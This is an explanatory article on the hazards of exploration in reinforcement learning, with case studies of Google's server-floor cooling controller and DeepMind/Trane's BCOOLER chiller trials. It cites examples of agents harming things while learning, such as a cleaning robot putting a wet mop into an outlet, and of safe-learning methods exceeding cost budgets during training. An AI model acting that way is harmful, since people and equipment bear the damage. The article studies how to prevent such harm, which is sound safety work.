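# What real-world reinforcement learning deployments reveal about the hazards of exploration

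## Exploration and why it is hazardous on a live system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts on its surroundings, observes what happens and receives a numerical score. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that score well.

A delivery robot can illustrate the basic terms. The state is what the robot can observe when it decides: its position, its battery charge and the crowd on the street ahead. An action is something it can do, such as taking the direct road or a detour. The reward is the number it receives afterwards, say 100 points for a delivery, minus one point for each unit of time on the way. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that total reward rises. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) define the terms in much the same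 way in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, and note that the agent's surroundings may be a machine, one person or a group of people, and that decisions may come every millisecond or twice a day.

Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to learn by trying them. Suppose a delivery robot can take two roads, one that gets a parcel there on time two days in three and another that does so only one day in three. If the robot tries each road once, there is a one-in-nine chance that the worse road succeeds and the better one fails. If it then always takes the road with the better record, it never corrects the error, because the worse road already has one success and the better road stays at zero. Exploitation means choosing the action that currently looks best, and exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. An agent needs both,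 even though every exploratory trip risks a late parcel.

Three common ways of exploring are:

- Random noise: the agent adds a small random amount to each command, such as a steering angle or a valve position.
- Epsilon-greedy choice: with a small probability, epsilon, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the best one it knows (a rule that has also run in a working chiller plant).
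- A bonus for uncertainty: the agent adds points to the score of actions it knows little about, so that it tends to try them.

None of these methods takes danger into account. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) called most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". The bonus is arguably the worst of the three in this respect, because it steers the agent towards whatever is least familiar. One well-known version, R-MAX, gives every poorly known action a bonus as large as the highest reward available anywhere.

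### A hazard separate from the reward and the final policy

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which researchers on safe exploration still cite for its statement of the problem, sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The designers may give the robot the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase because that makes cleaning faster. They may have the right objective but find it impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right, but the robot may cause harm while it is still learning. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it might try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Even if the reward included a heavy penalty for electrical fires, the robot would still have to learn that this causes them, and without other information it would learn by causing one.

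Exploration is hazardous because it leads an agent to try the actions it has the least data on. The agent bases its predictions on actions it has already taken, so its predictions are worst for these. More experience does not remove the hazard, because once the agent can predict what an action will do, taking that action is no longer exploration.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, measures unsafe behaviour separately from reward. Each task assigns a cost to behaviour such as speeding or entering a hazard zone, with a budget of 25 cost units per episode. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to respect a speed limit, all four safe-learning methods tested finished within the budget, so their final scores would not show that three had exceeded it during training. The average overshoot of one of these, P3O, was larger than the budget itself.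 The fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within the budget but barely learned the task. On two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the budget during training because the agent first had to discover which behaviours were unsafe.

This pattern did not appear on two other tasks, where no method ever exceeded the limit. The limit on those tasks was loose enough that even an agent that ignored it ended within it. All of these tasks were also simulated, so exceeding the limit damaged nothing. But *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithms for learning under constraints offer safety only once training has converged. On real hardware, the violations before that point would be accidents.

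### How small risks add up

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 untried actions is harmful, and that nothing marks the harmful ones beforehand. Write p for this probability, 0.001. A single trial is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For 1,000 trials this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. For 100 trials it is about 10%, and for 3,000 about 95%.

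An automatic controller can run many exploratory trials in a short time. If it chooses a setting every five minutes, it makes 288 choices a day, and if a tenth of those are exploratory, it reaches 1,000 exploratory trials in about five weeks. The chance of any harm over those trials stays below 5% only if fewer than about 1 in 19,500 exploratory actions are harmful.

Real trials are rarely independent. Harmful actions tend to cluster, for instance near the end of a valve's travel. Clustering lowers the chance that an agent takes at least one harmful action, but the average stays at one per 1,000 trials. An agent can also learn to avoid repeating a harmful action, but only after taking it once.

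### Mistakes that an agent cannot undo

How much a first harm matters depends on whether the system can recover from it. An agent that lets a room run too warm for ten minutes before cooling it learns something useful and does little harm, but a robot that falls down a stairwell may never use what it learned.

Averages can hide this difference. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, by Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), the delivery robot can take a direct route through a crowd in 10 time steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a safe route in 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, so an agent that maximises the average for a single trip goes through the crowd. Over many trips, it will almost surely be destroyed. Its chance of surviving 500 direct trips is below 1%, and its expected lifetime earnings are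 about 8,900 points. On the safe route, it passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The robot in this example repeats a known risk, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps exploring and taking risks it does not know.

Much of the theory of exploration had ignored such losses. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed that algorithms with strong exploration guarantees tend to assume ergodicity, the condition that from any state, some policy leads to any other state. Informally, this means "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They considered the assumption impractical for most physical systems, which would break before any reasonable amount of exploration. A novice learning to fly a model helicopter, by contrast, lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely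 if the power is cut.

Moldovan and Abbeel formalized that caution using a home state, such as the helicopter standing on the ground, and a safety level δ, such as 0.95. An exploration policy is δ-safe if, when the operators recall the system, some return policy brings it back to the home state with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the system works.

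They used small counter-examples to show that two simpler definitions of safety fail. Forbidding a list of unsafe states and actions fails because the same action can be part of a safe plan or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often, so safety is a property of the whole policy. Requiring only that a way back exists fails because the agent may not know where it is. For example, the exit may be on the left in one plausible map and on the right in another.

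Under their definition, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer can handle, which keeps the guarantee but may rule out some safe and informative exploration. In their simulations, which included a Martian terrain, the method explored better than standard methods.

Exploration can also cause losses that aren't physical. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that learn when to send a person a prompt. Badly timed prompts can lead the person to delete the app, which leaves the agent no chance to do better.

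In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent can never stop testing courses of action that keep becoming available, because one of them might turn out to be better. If each test of one course has at least a probability p of destroying the agent, the probability of destruction within n tests is at least 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. They proved that, if no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 either something destroys the agent or its opportunities for destruction run out. They count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an advanced agent that could no longer reach any dangerous state would have lost most of its abilities.

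Engineers do not ask for a guarantee that broad. Practical agents explore less over time or have only a narrow range of actions, so the theorem does not mean they are doomed. It does suggest that a cleverer exploration scheme cannot provide both universal optimality and survival. Cohen and colleagues gave up the universal guarantee and proposed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less.

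### Why prior knowledge is necessary

Safe exploration needs a source of prior knowledge, such as a mentor. An agent can't tell from its own record whether an action it has never tried is harmful. Vignola and colleagues call safety "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge, because no one can certify any policy as safe. Their method starts with a model of the machine that has a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that would be safe for every version of the machine within that limit.

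Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, supply the knowledge as a cautious policy, which engineers can obtain from recorded data or a simulator. While the agent explores, their program adds up the safety cost so far in the episode. To this it adds a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the agent takes its next action and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes control immediately. Poor performance during learning is acceptable under this scheme, but the cost limit must hold in every episode. They prove that it does, with high probability, provided that the assumptions about the machine are correct. That proviso carries a lot of weight. Engineers who underestimate the error in their model lose the guarantee, and they may not find out until something breaks. (Safe Bayesian optimisation, an older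 method with similar guarantees, has worked on real equipment but handles only a few parameters.)

Even crude prior knowledge helps make exploration safer. Amodei and colleagues remarked that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. In practice, they wrote, engineers often hard-code such knowledge as a rule. A learning helicopter, for example, might have an override that makes it climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. They thought such rules worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them in advance, but they doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. Asking a person to approve risky actions was also difficult, since an agent may explore too often or too fast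 for anyone to judge each step.

### Four degrees of live learning

Real deployments differ in how much of this risk they take on. They fall roughly into four degrees, from the least live learning to the most:

- Simulator training followed by a frozen policy. The agent makes its exploratory mistakes in software, and the policy that reaches the real system no longer changes. It can still fail where the simulator is wrong, but it is not experimenting.
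- Offline learning. The agent learns from recorded data, such as the logs of an older controller, without trying new actions on the system. The uncertainty returns when the new policy goes live and does something the logs do not cover.
- Live exploration within limits. The agent tries new actions on the real system, inside a range that engineers have set beforehand, often with a conventional controller ready to take over.
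- Open-ended learning in deployment. The agent goes on changing as a result of real use, and nobody can list its possible actions in advance. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is an example.

Online and offline learning are not sharply separated in practice. Gazi and colleagues describe practical systems as cycles in which an agent learns while deployed, people analyse the data offline, and then they deploy a revised agent. A team that retrains a policy offline and redeploys it every week is, in effect, exploring slowly.

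Many celebrated "real-world" results involve no live exploration. Gazi and colleagues note that the agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo learned entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed controller. Walking robots are the strongest commercial example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed robots that had at least some success outside simulation and graded each result on a scale from limited laboratory tests to commercial products. The more mature results had mostly gone from simulator to robot with no further training. Successful learning on the real machine was "much rarer", and most areas of robotics still lacked mechanisms for exploring safely, so people had to reset the robots and keep them safe.

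That survey is two years old, but Vignola and colleagues still describe reinforcement learning in 2026 as largely limited to settings with an accurate simulator or good demonstrations. A robot's success is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of exploration unless the robot learned partly on physical hardware.

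## Random control of a Google server floor

A controller on the server floor of a large Google data centre learned entirely on physical equipment in use. Its initial model predicted no change, whatever the controller did. It moved the floor's fans and water valves at random for about three hours, then took over the cooling. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), who report the trial in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, call this reinforcement learning. Control engineers would call the random phase system identification, which means experimenting on a machine to find out how it responds to commands. The trial is eight years old and data centres have changed since, but it is still useful because its exploration followed a simple written rule for a fixed time, and the researchers compared it with learning from ordinary operation.

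### The plant and its uninformative records

The servers stood in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles. Air handling units, machines that blow air past chilled water, sent cool air into the cold aisles. The servers drew it in, warmed it and blew it out into the hot aisles, and from there it returned to the units. There were many dozens of units, each with two controls: the fan speed, which sets the airflow, and the valve opening, which sets how much chilled water the unit uses. (DeepMind's separate system for Google dealt with the plant that chills the water.)

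The two most important measurements were the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between the cold and hot aisles. Servers take in air from the cold aisle, and if it gets too hot, it can slow or damage them. The pressure difference keeps cool air flowing through the servers, so their own small fans do less work. The floor is cheapest to run when both measurements are close to their upper limits without exceeding them. The controller could not influence the heat from the servers or the temperature of the incoming water. The researchers called these disturbances.

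Until then, each unit had its own PID controller, a standard feedback device that corrects a measured value based on its current error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Each controller monitored nearby pressure sensors and kept the air leaving its unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. Because the controllers worked separately, some units could be nearly idle while others ran at full capacity, so a supervisory program used rules of thumb to rebalance them.

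These controllers had left plenty of records, but they had kept conditions too steady for the records to be very informative. If the air leaving a unit is always two degrees warmer than the water entering it, a model can predict the air temperature almost perfectly by adding two to the water temperature, without learning anything about the valve. It may also learn to predict that nothing changes. Either prediction fails once a new controller starts moving the valve differently. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found similarly limited data in a Chinese commercial data centre, where several PID-controlled fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing industrial records, suggests that engineers agree a deliberate test with the plant's staff when the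 history is mostly steady.

Routine records can also hide a mistaken belief. Bitmead (2025), in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, describes a sugar mill from the mid-1990s where one controller closed a flap whenever the load on the rollers rose. Engineers had long assumed that the flap affected the load. They switched off the feedback for about eight minutes and moved the flap. The load barely changed, but the cane in the feed chute rose almost to its upper limit. The old arrangement had worked, slowly, because a second controller passed its corrections on indirectly. The test was informative because it disturbed the mill, and Bitmead argues more generally that control performance suffers somewhat while engineers collect informative data.

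### The exploration rule

Google's rule for each fan and each valve was

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn uniformly from −Δ to +Δ.

Here u[t] is the current setting and u[t+1] the setting 30 seconds later. Suppose a fan may run between 40% and 60% of full speed, with Δ equal to 5 points. If it is at 58% and the draw is +4, the sum is 62%, so the rule sets the fan to 60%.

The researchers based the limits u_min and u_max on records of past operation, which were too uniform to show how the floor worked but did show which settings it had already tolerated. For a floor with no records, they suggested starting with a cautious range and widening it gradually. The cap Δ was meant to protect the hardware, which large swings in fan speed or valve position can wear out over time.

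Each random draw was added to the current setting, so the controls wandered gradually. Away from the limits, the typical distance from the starting point after n steps is Δ√(n/3), or about 1.8Δ after five minutes. This gave temperatures along the racks, which respond slowly, time to change. The draws were independent for each control, so one unit's effect can be distinguished from its neighbour's. Every command in the 360 steps over three hours was exploratory, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent acts randomly only occasionally.

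Both limits are action constraints, meaning they restrict what the controller may command, so a program can check each command before sending it. The rule does not depend on temperature. A NIPS reviewer of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) asked whether the team had only limited the size of the steps or had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published paper mentions only the limits on the controls, and it describes no fallback controller (a trusted conventional controller that takes over when something goes wrong). The working data centre presumably had alarms and staff, but it is unclear how much they contributed to safety.

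### From random moves to control

The model that came out of this was a set of weighted sums. It predicted each sensor's next reading from the last five readings, the last five control settings and the latest disturbances:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1].

In this formula, x stands for the temperatures and pressures, u for the fan and valve settings, and d for the disturbances. The program learned the weights A, B and C by finding values that made the squared prediction errors small, and it revised them after each new measurement. A linear approximation was good enough within the narrow range where the floor operated, although real airflow is not linear.

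The researchers specified in advance which sensors could depend on which units, so the claim that the controller started with "little or no prior knowledge" needs some qualification. For example, a cold-aisle temperature could depend on fans at no more than the six closest units. They also used the same model weights for similar parts of the floor, so the model learned about many places from each random move. Without this knowledge of the layout, three hours would probably have been too short.

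The controller then used model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it searched for the sequence of fan and valve settings that its model predicted would have the lowest penalty. The penalty grew with the squared distance from the target temperatures and pressures and with fan and water use. The controller carried out only the first step before measuring and planning again, which limits the damage from a wrong forecast. The range limits and the cap on changes still applied.

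The program kept updating the model during this phase, but only when a prediction was off by more than twice its usual error. Without this rule, the steady data from good control would have outweighed what the model had learned from exploring.

### Three hours of exploration against a week of records

To find out whether the random phase was worth having, Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data:

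- Exploration: 3 hours of random walks.
- Routine records: a week of operation under the PID controllers, 56 times as much data.
- Best guesses: 3 hours in which the controller always chose the settings that looked best under its current model, within the safe range but with no exploratory actions.

Each model then ran the floor for about a day with the same targets. The costs below combine fan power and water use in the controller's own units. The costs cover only readings within 0.25 °C of the target temperature and close to the target pressure.

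| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | Exploration | Routine records | Best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The exploration model was cheapest in every row. Overall, the model trained on routine records cost 7% more and the best-guess model 27% more.

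The 7% figure is the less certain of these results. The selection kept 85.8% of the data for the exploration model but only 77.2% for the routine-records model, which strayed from its targets more often. Over all the data, the average costs were nearly equal, at 115.9 and 116.6. The researchers warn that these raw averages are not directly comparable, because both the conditions and the accuracy of control differed, and a controller can achieve a low cost by letting the floor run warm. With one day per model and no repeats, the safest conclusion is that three hours of exploration at least matched a week of routine data and probably beat it.

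The gap to the best-guess model is harder to attribute to differences in conditions. The same referee pointed out that this model happened to run with warmer incoming water, but reweighting its costs in the four conditions to match the mix during the exploration model's run lowers its average only from 140.4 to about 137. Its raw average, 139.9, was also far above the others.

Always acting on the best guess fails because the resulting data can fit more than one model of the system. Suppose the next temperature error is a times the present error plus b times the control setting, and the controller always sets the control to −0.5 times the error. The data then determine only a − 0.5b. The pair a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and the pair a = 1.0, b = 0.6 both give 0.7, so no amount of such data can distinguish them, even though a stronger correction would have a different effect in each case. Simchowitz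 and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, used this ambiguity to prove that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, any learner incurs an extra cost that grows at least with the square root of the running time. Adding plain random noise to the best guess achieves that rate. They note that such simple exploration can do very badly in reinforcement learning generally, so the success of random moves on a nearly linear server floor is little evidence that they would work in more complicated systems.

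The best-guess controller kept temperatures and pressures near their targets about as often as the exploration model did. Not exploring wasted power and water here, but there was no sign of overheating.

In a separate one-day test, the exploration model held the same kind of target as the old PID controllers. Its cost averaged 116.7, compared with 142.2 over a week of PID control. The PID controllers cost less when the water was cool and the load was low, and they kept temperatures closer to the target. The researchers estimated that the model could cut the floor's cooling bill by about 9%, but said a precise figure would need longer experiments.

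### Why random action was tolerable

The researchers describe the exploration as safe and report no damage. Three features of the floor probably account for much of this.

A server warms little in a 30-second step. Ibrahim (2013) measured a typical server of the period and found that it absorbed about 11.1 kilojoules for each degree of warming. A 350-watt server that shed none of its heat would therefore warm by about 1 °C, on average, in one step. The random rule only nudged the cooling, so the real changes should have been much smaller, and staff would have had minutes to step in. That time matters because a complete loss of cooling is serious. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago, with no known link to a learning controller, stopped trading on CME's markets for more than 10 hours, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After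 10-Hour Outage* (2025).

The safe ranges were also known in advance, but they covered each control separately. The rule allowed all the fans around one aisle to run at their lowest speeds at once, although past data could show only that each fan had run that slowly without trouble.

The number of units made such a combination unlikely. If six nearby fans vary independently, their average strays only about 40% as far as a single fan does, so neighbouring units tend to offset one unit's bad draw. A single large cooling unit under the same rule would have had no neighbours to compensate for it.

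Other operators have been more cautious. Zhan and colleagues called it "nearly impossible" to train on a live cooling system and learned from recorded data instead. The operator at first let them control only 4 of the 11 units in a room. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the Google work but warns of thermal risks from online learning. Meta explored in a simulator instead. Google had the advantage of running both the research and the building.

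### Rare conditions, drift and newer data centres

Running 360 steps without harm is weak statistical evidence of safety. If each step had independently carried a 1-in-120 chance of causing harm, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 5%. The physics of the floor is more reassuring than the number of harmless steps, but only for conditions like those of the test. During most of the reported operation, incoming water was at roughly 20 to 21 °C and servers ran at 65% to 85% of maximum load. A three-hour test is too short to include a heatwave and is unlikely to include a chiller failure.

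Lazic and colleagues noted in a footnote that long-running operation might need further exploration to handle rare conditions and drift, the gradual change that occurs as parts age or people replace servers, but they did not test this. More random moves would be riskier if unusual conditions triggered them, because the floor might then have less cooling to spare. The literature review in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) mentions later attempts to make online exploration safer by having the model estimate its own uncertainty.

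The planner also treated server heat and water temperature as constant over each forecast. Replanning every 30 seconds corrected for slow changes, but *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) says the power demand of AI clusters is practically impossible to forecast accurately because queries arrive at random.

The newest AI halls also use different hardware. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes fanless servers that are cooled entirely by liquid and don't need cold aisles. Davis (2025), in *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow*, notes that spare cooling equipment is usually uneconomical or impractical with current liquid designs, and that these designs can shorten the time servers keep running on backup power. Such a hall would probably have less margin for random changes to its coolant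 flow than Google's server floor had in 2018 for random changes to its fans and valves.

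## Daily learning in chiller plants run by Google and Trane

In August 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that a learning program was directly controlling cooling in several Google data centres. The program ran the plants that chill the water and was separate from the server-floor controller.

At first, the program only recommended settings. Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with the engineer who led the project, describes a 2016 pilot in which staff entered these settings by hand. At a site in Iowa, Gao and the operators thought the recommendations had to be wrong, but energy use fell when they tried them. The operators grew tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next instruction and wanted the software to make the changes itself.

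Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the system that followed. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination to the plant. They list eight safety mechanisms:

- Uncertainty estimation: the program discards actions when it has low confidence in them.
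- Two-layer verification: the program checks its choice against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own.
- Continuous monitoring: software watches for violations of the safety limits.
- Automatic failover: after a violation, the system switches to a neutral state.
- Smooth transfer: the switch avoids sudden changes to the plant.
- Constant communication between the program, which runs in the cloud, and the plant.
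- Rules as backup: conventional automation takes over when AI control ends.
- Human override: operators can end AI control at any time.

Half of these concern how to leave AI control. Gamble and Gao also kept the program within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12% when autonomous control began to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase to the growing amount of training data. But they measured savings against the plants' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, demand or equipment may also have contributed. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to other operators in judging their own sites. The industry still cites Google's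 figure from the 2016 pilot, a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy.

During a tornado watch, the program changed a Midwestern plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). Closer inspection showed that the change saved energy in those conditions. A useful discovery and a mistake can look the same at first, so a human override works best when the plant changes slowly enough for someone to investigate.

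It is unclear how much the Google system explored. Gamble and Gao describe removing uncertain actions, but they do not describe deliberately trying any. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because public evidence does not rule out ordinary predictive control. The best evidence that it was reinforcement learning comes from a later DeepMind project, whose developers published its details and described its core algorithm as similar to the Google system's.

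### The Trane trials

That project was BCOOLER, an agent that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a supplier of cooling equipment and building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at a university chiller plant that served several campus buildings and at a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. One trial ran from July to November 2021.

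In plants like these, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it through the buildings and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, normally controls which machines run and gives them setpoints, which are targets, such as a water temperature, for a simpler controller on the machine to maintain.

BCOOLER took over choosing the setpoints and left those simpler controllers in place. Gao favours the same division of labour and calls controlling how fast a valve opens "a terrible application of AI". The building's control system also ran its own safety checks and could modify a command before passing it on.

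Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. The settings included the water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The team had no accurate simulator, so BCOOLER had to learn from the plant's records and the results of its own actions.

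Besides action constraints, such as a maximum chiller setpoint, BCOOLER had observation constraints, which limit how the plant may respond to a command. For example, the temperature at a particular sensor might have to stay at or below 45 °F. BCOOLER could only forecast whether the plant would stay within such a limit, and weather or demand could make the forecast wrong.

### How BCOOLER chose its settings

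Each decision had four steps:

1. Generate candidates. The program built about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every action constraint. For each continuous setting, it sampled mostly values near the current one and a few further away.
2. Predict the results. Ten neural networks forecast each candidate's average power use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each restricted measurement would reach.
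3. Remove risky candidates. The program discarded any candidate that it predicted would break an observation constraint.
4. Choose. It usually took the candidate that looked cheapest to run, and occasionally explored.

The ten networks had the same structure but started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order. They therefore tended to agree where data were plentiful and disagree where data were scarce. The program used their average forecast, μ, and the spread between them, σ (the standard deviation), in this rule:

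- Keep action a only if μ_c(a) + ασ_c(a) ≤ u, for each measurement c with an upper limit u.
- With probability 95%, choose the remaining action with the lowest μ_E(a) + ασ_E(a), where E is energy use.
- With probability 5%, pick a remaining action at random, with probability proportional to exp(β[ασ_E(a) − μ_E(a)]).

The team set α to 1 and β to 0.01. The networks' disagreement about energy counted against an action when BCOOLER exploited and in the action's favour when BCOOLER explored. Disagreement about a safety limit always counted against the action.

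Suppose that action A has a forecast of 500 kW with a spread of 5, and action B has 510 kW with a spread of 40. When exploiting, BCOOLER adds the spread to each forecast, compares 505 with 550, and picks A. When exploring, it subtracts the spread and negates the result, which gives A a score of −495 and B a score of −470. B is then more likely to be chosen than A by a factor of exp(0.25), or about 1.28. Now suppose that the water must also stay at or below 45 °F, and the temperature forecasts are 44.5 °F with a spread of 0.3 for A and 44.2 °F with a spread of 1.0 for B. Adding the spread gives cautious forecasts of 44.8 °F for A and 45.2 °F for B, so BCOOLER removes B before exploration can select it.

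This is a considerable improvement on a plain uncertainty bonus, which has no such filter. If the scores are in kilowatts, as in this example, the preference among the remaining actions is also weak. An exploratory choice would then be nearly random among those actions, and its safety would depend almost entirely on the filter.

The filter had a thin margin. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution and σ measured them correctly, an action that only just passed the filter would break its limit about 16% of the time. The spread also measures only disagreement among the ten networks, so an error they all shared would not widen it. Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to satisfy the observation constraints if its forecasts were right, and the sites could tolerate a small amount of violation.

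BCOOLER made 288 decisions a day and explored on 5 per cent of them, so it took about 14 exploratory actions on each full day in control. It controlled each plant on alternate days for three months, or about 45 days, which comes to about 650 exploratory actions per site and 1,300 in all. By comparison, the random walk on Google's server floor took 360 exploratory steps in three hours.

Luo and colleagues mention no damage to equipment. Even if there was none, that would be weak statistical evidence of safety, as on the server floor. If 1,300 independent trials caused no harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 430 at the 95% confidence level.

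The program retrained its networks every day with the latest data, so its policy changed slightly from day to day. Its actions could therefore be surprising even when it wasn't exploring, because the setting it rated best could be one that the plant had never used.

The team did not use the learned model to decide how many chillers to run or in what order to start them. Each chiller had to go at least two hours between switching on and off to protect the equipment, but the model accounted for only the next 15 minutes, so the team wrote separate rules for how many chillers to run. They left the starting order to the existing system because the order's effects on wear take weeks to appear.

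### Savings of 9% and 13%

To compare the controllers fairly, the team alternated BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations from day to day. It discarded data from the two hours after each switch, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's choices, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the university campus and 13% less in the commercial complex.

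This is stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance. The conventional controller was also fairly hard to beat, because engineers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trials. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings at an average plant. They say that occupants' comfort stayed the same, judging by the limits building managers had set.

BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low demand. When the plant was close to full capacity, there were fewer ways to run it. At one site, cumulative savings rose over the trial, but the reason is unclear. During that time, BCOOLER gathered more data, engineers fixed software faults, and autumn weather may have left more room for improvement.

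Part of the gain came from using more energy in the cooling towers to save a larger amount in the chillers. The conventional rules kept a fixed temperature target for the water returning from the towers, but BCOOLER often set a lower one.

### Limits that nobody had written down

Luo and colleagues needed 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The facility managers could recognize a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone as inequalities. The team compiled the constraints through long discussions with the managers and Trane.

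Some of the limits were complicated. One was

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂)))).

t₁ is a temperature, and the other symbols are plant measurements and values chosen by the managers, some of which could change over time. The formula seems to describe a ceiling that varies with o₁. Suppose the base value falls from 48 to 42 °F as o₁ rises from 60 to 80 °F. At 70 °F the base is 45 °F, and the allowance of 3 makes the ceiling 48 °F, provided this is below the absolute maximum h₃. A facility manager might understand this at a glance from a graph, but it is easy to make a mistake when writing it for a program.

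Most mistakes were on the side of caution. In some five-minute rounds, BCOOLER produced no action because filtering had removed every option. The engineers found that the limits conflicted, even though each could be sensible by itself, and the team had to work out with Trane which ones the plant needed.

The team found other errors by comparing the two controllers. Several times, the Sequence of Operations had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, and Trane agreed to relax those limits. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers broke them. BCOOLER satisfied the other limits most of the time, about as often as the Sequence of Operations did.

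A violation in these trials could therefore mean a badly run plant or a badly written limit, so the violation rate is a poor measure of danger. A missing limit is harder to detect than one that is too strict. Somebody notices an overly strict limit when it eventually blocks a useful action, but a missing limit has no effect until the agent does something the limit should have prevented. The conventional controller's past behaviour doesn't help much in identifying missing limits, because the agent's purpose is to find settings that controller never tried.

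### Models that ignored their own actions

As on the Google server floor, the historical records varied too little to show the effects of new settings. They covered less than a year of operation under the fixed rules of the Sequence of Operations. As a result, BCOOLER's early networks made forecasts that did not depend on the settings, although their average error looked good.

This was also a potential safety problem, because the filter in step 3 relied on the same networks. A network that ignores an action predicts the same temperature whether the setting is mild or extreme. If all ten networks ignore it, their predictions may be so similar that σ stays small and doesn't reveal the error.

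The engineers looked for the fault by changing one setting in a recorded situation and checking whether the forecast changed as experts and data suggested it should. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The team combined the results for a few dozen such relationships into a score, which became the main test of whether a new model could run the plant, rather than ordinary prediction error.

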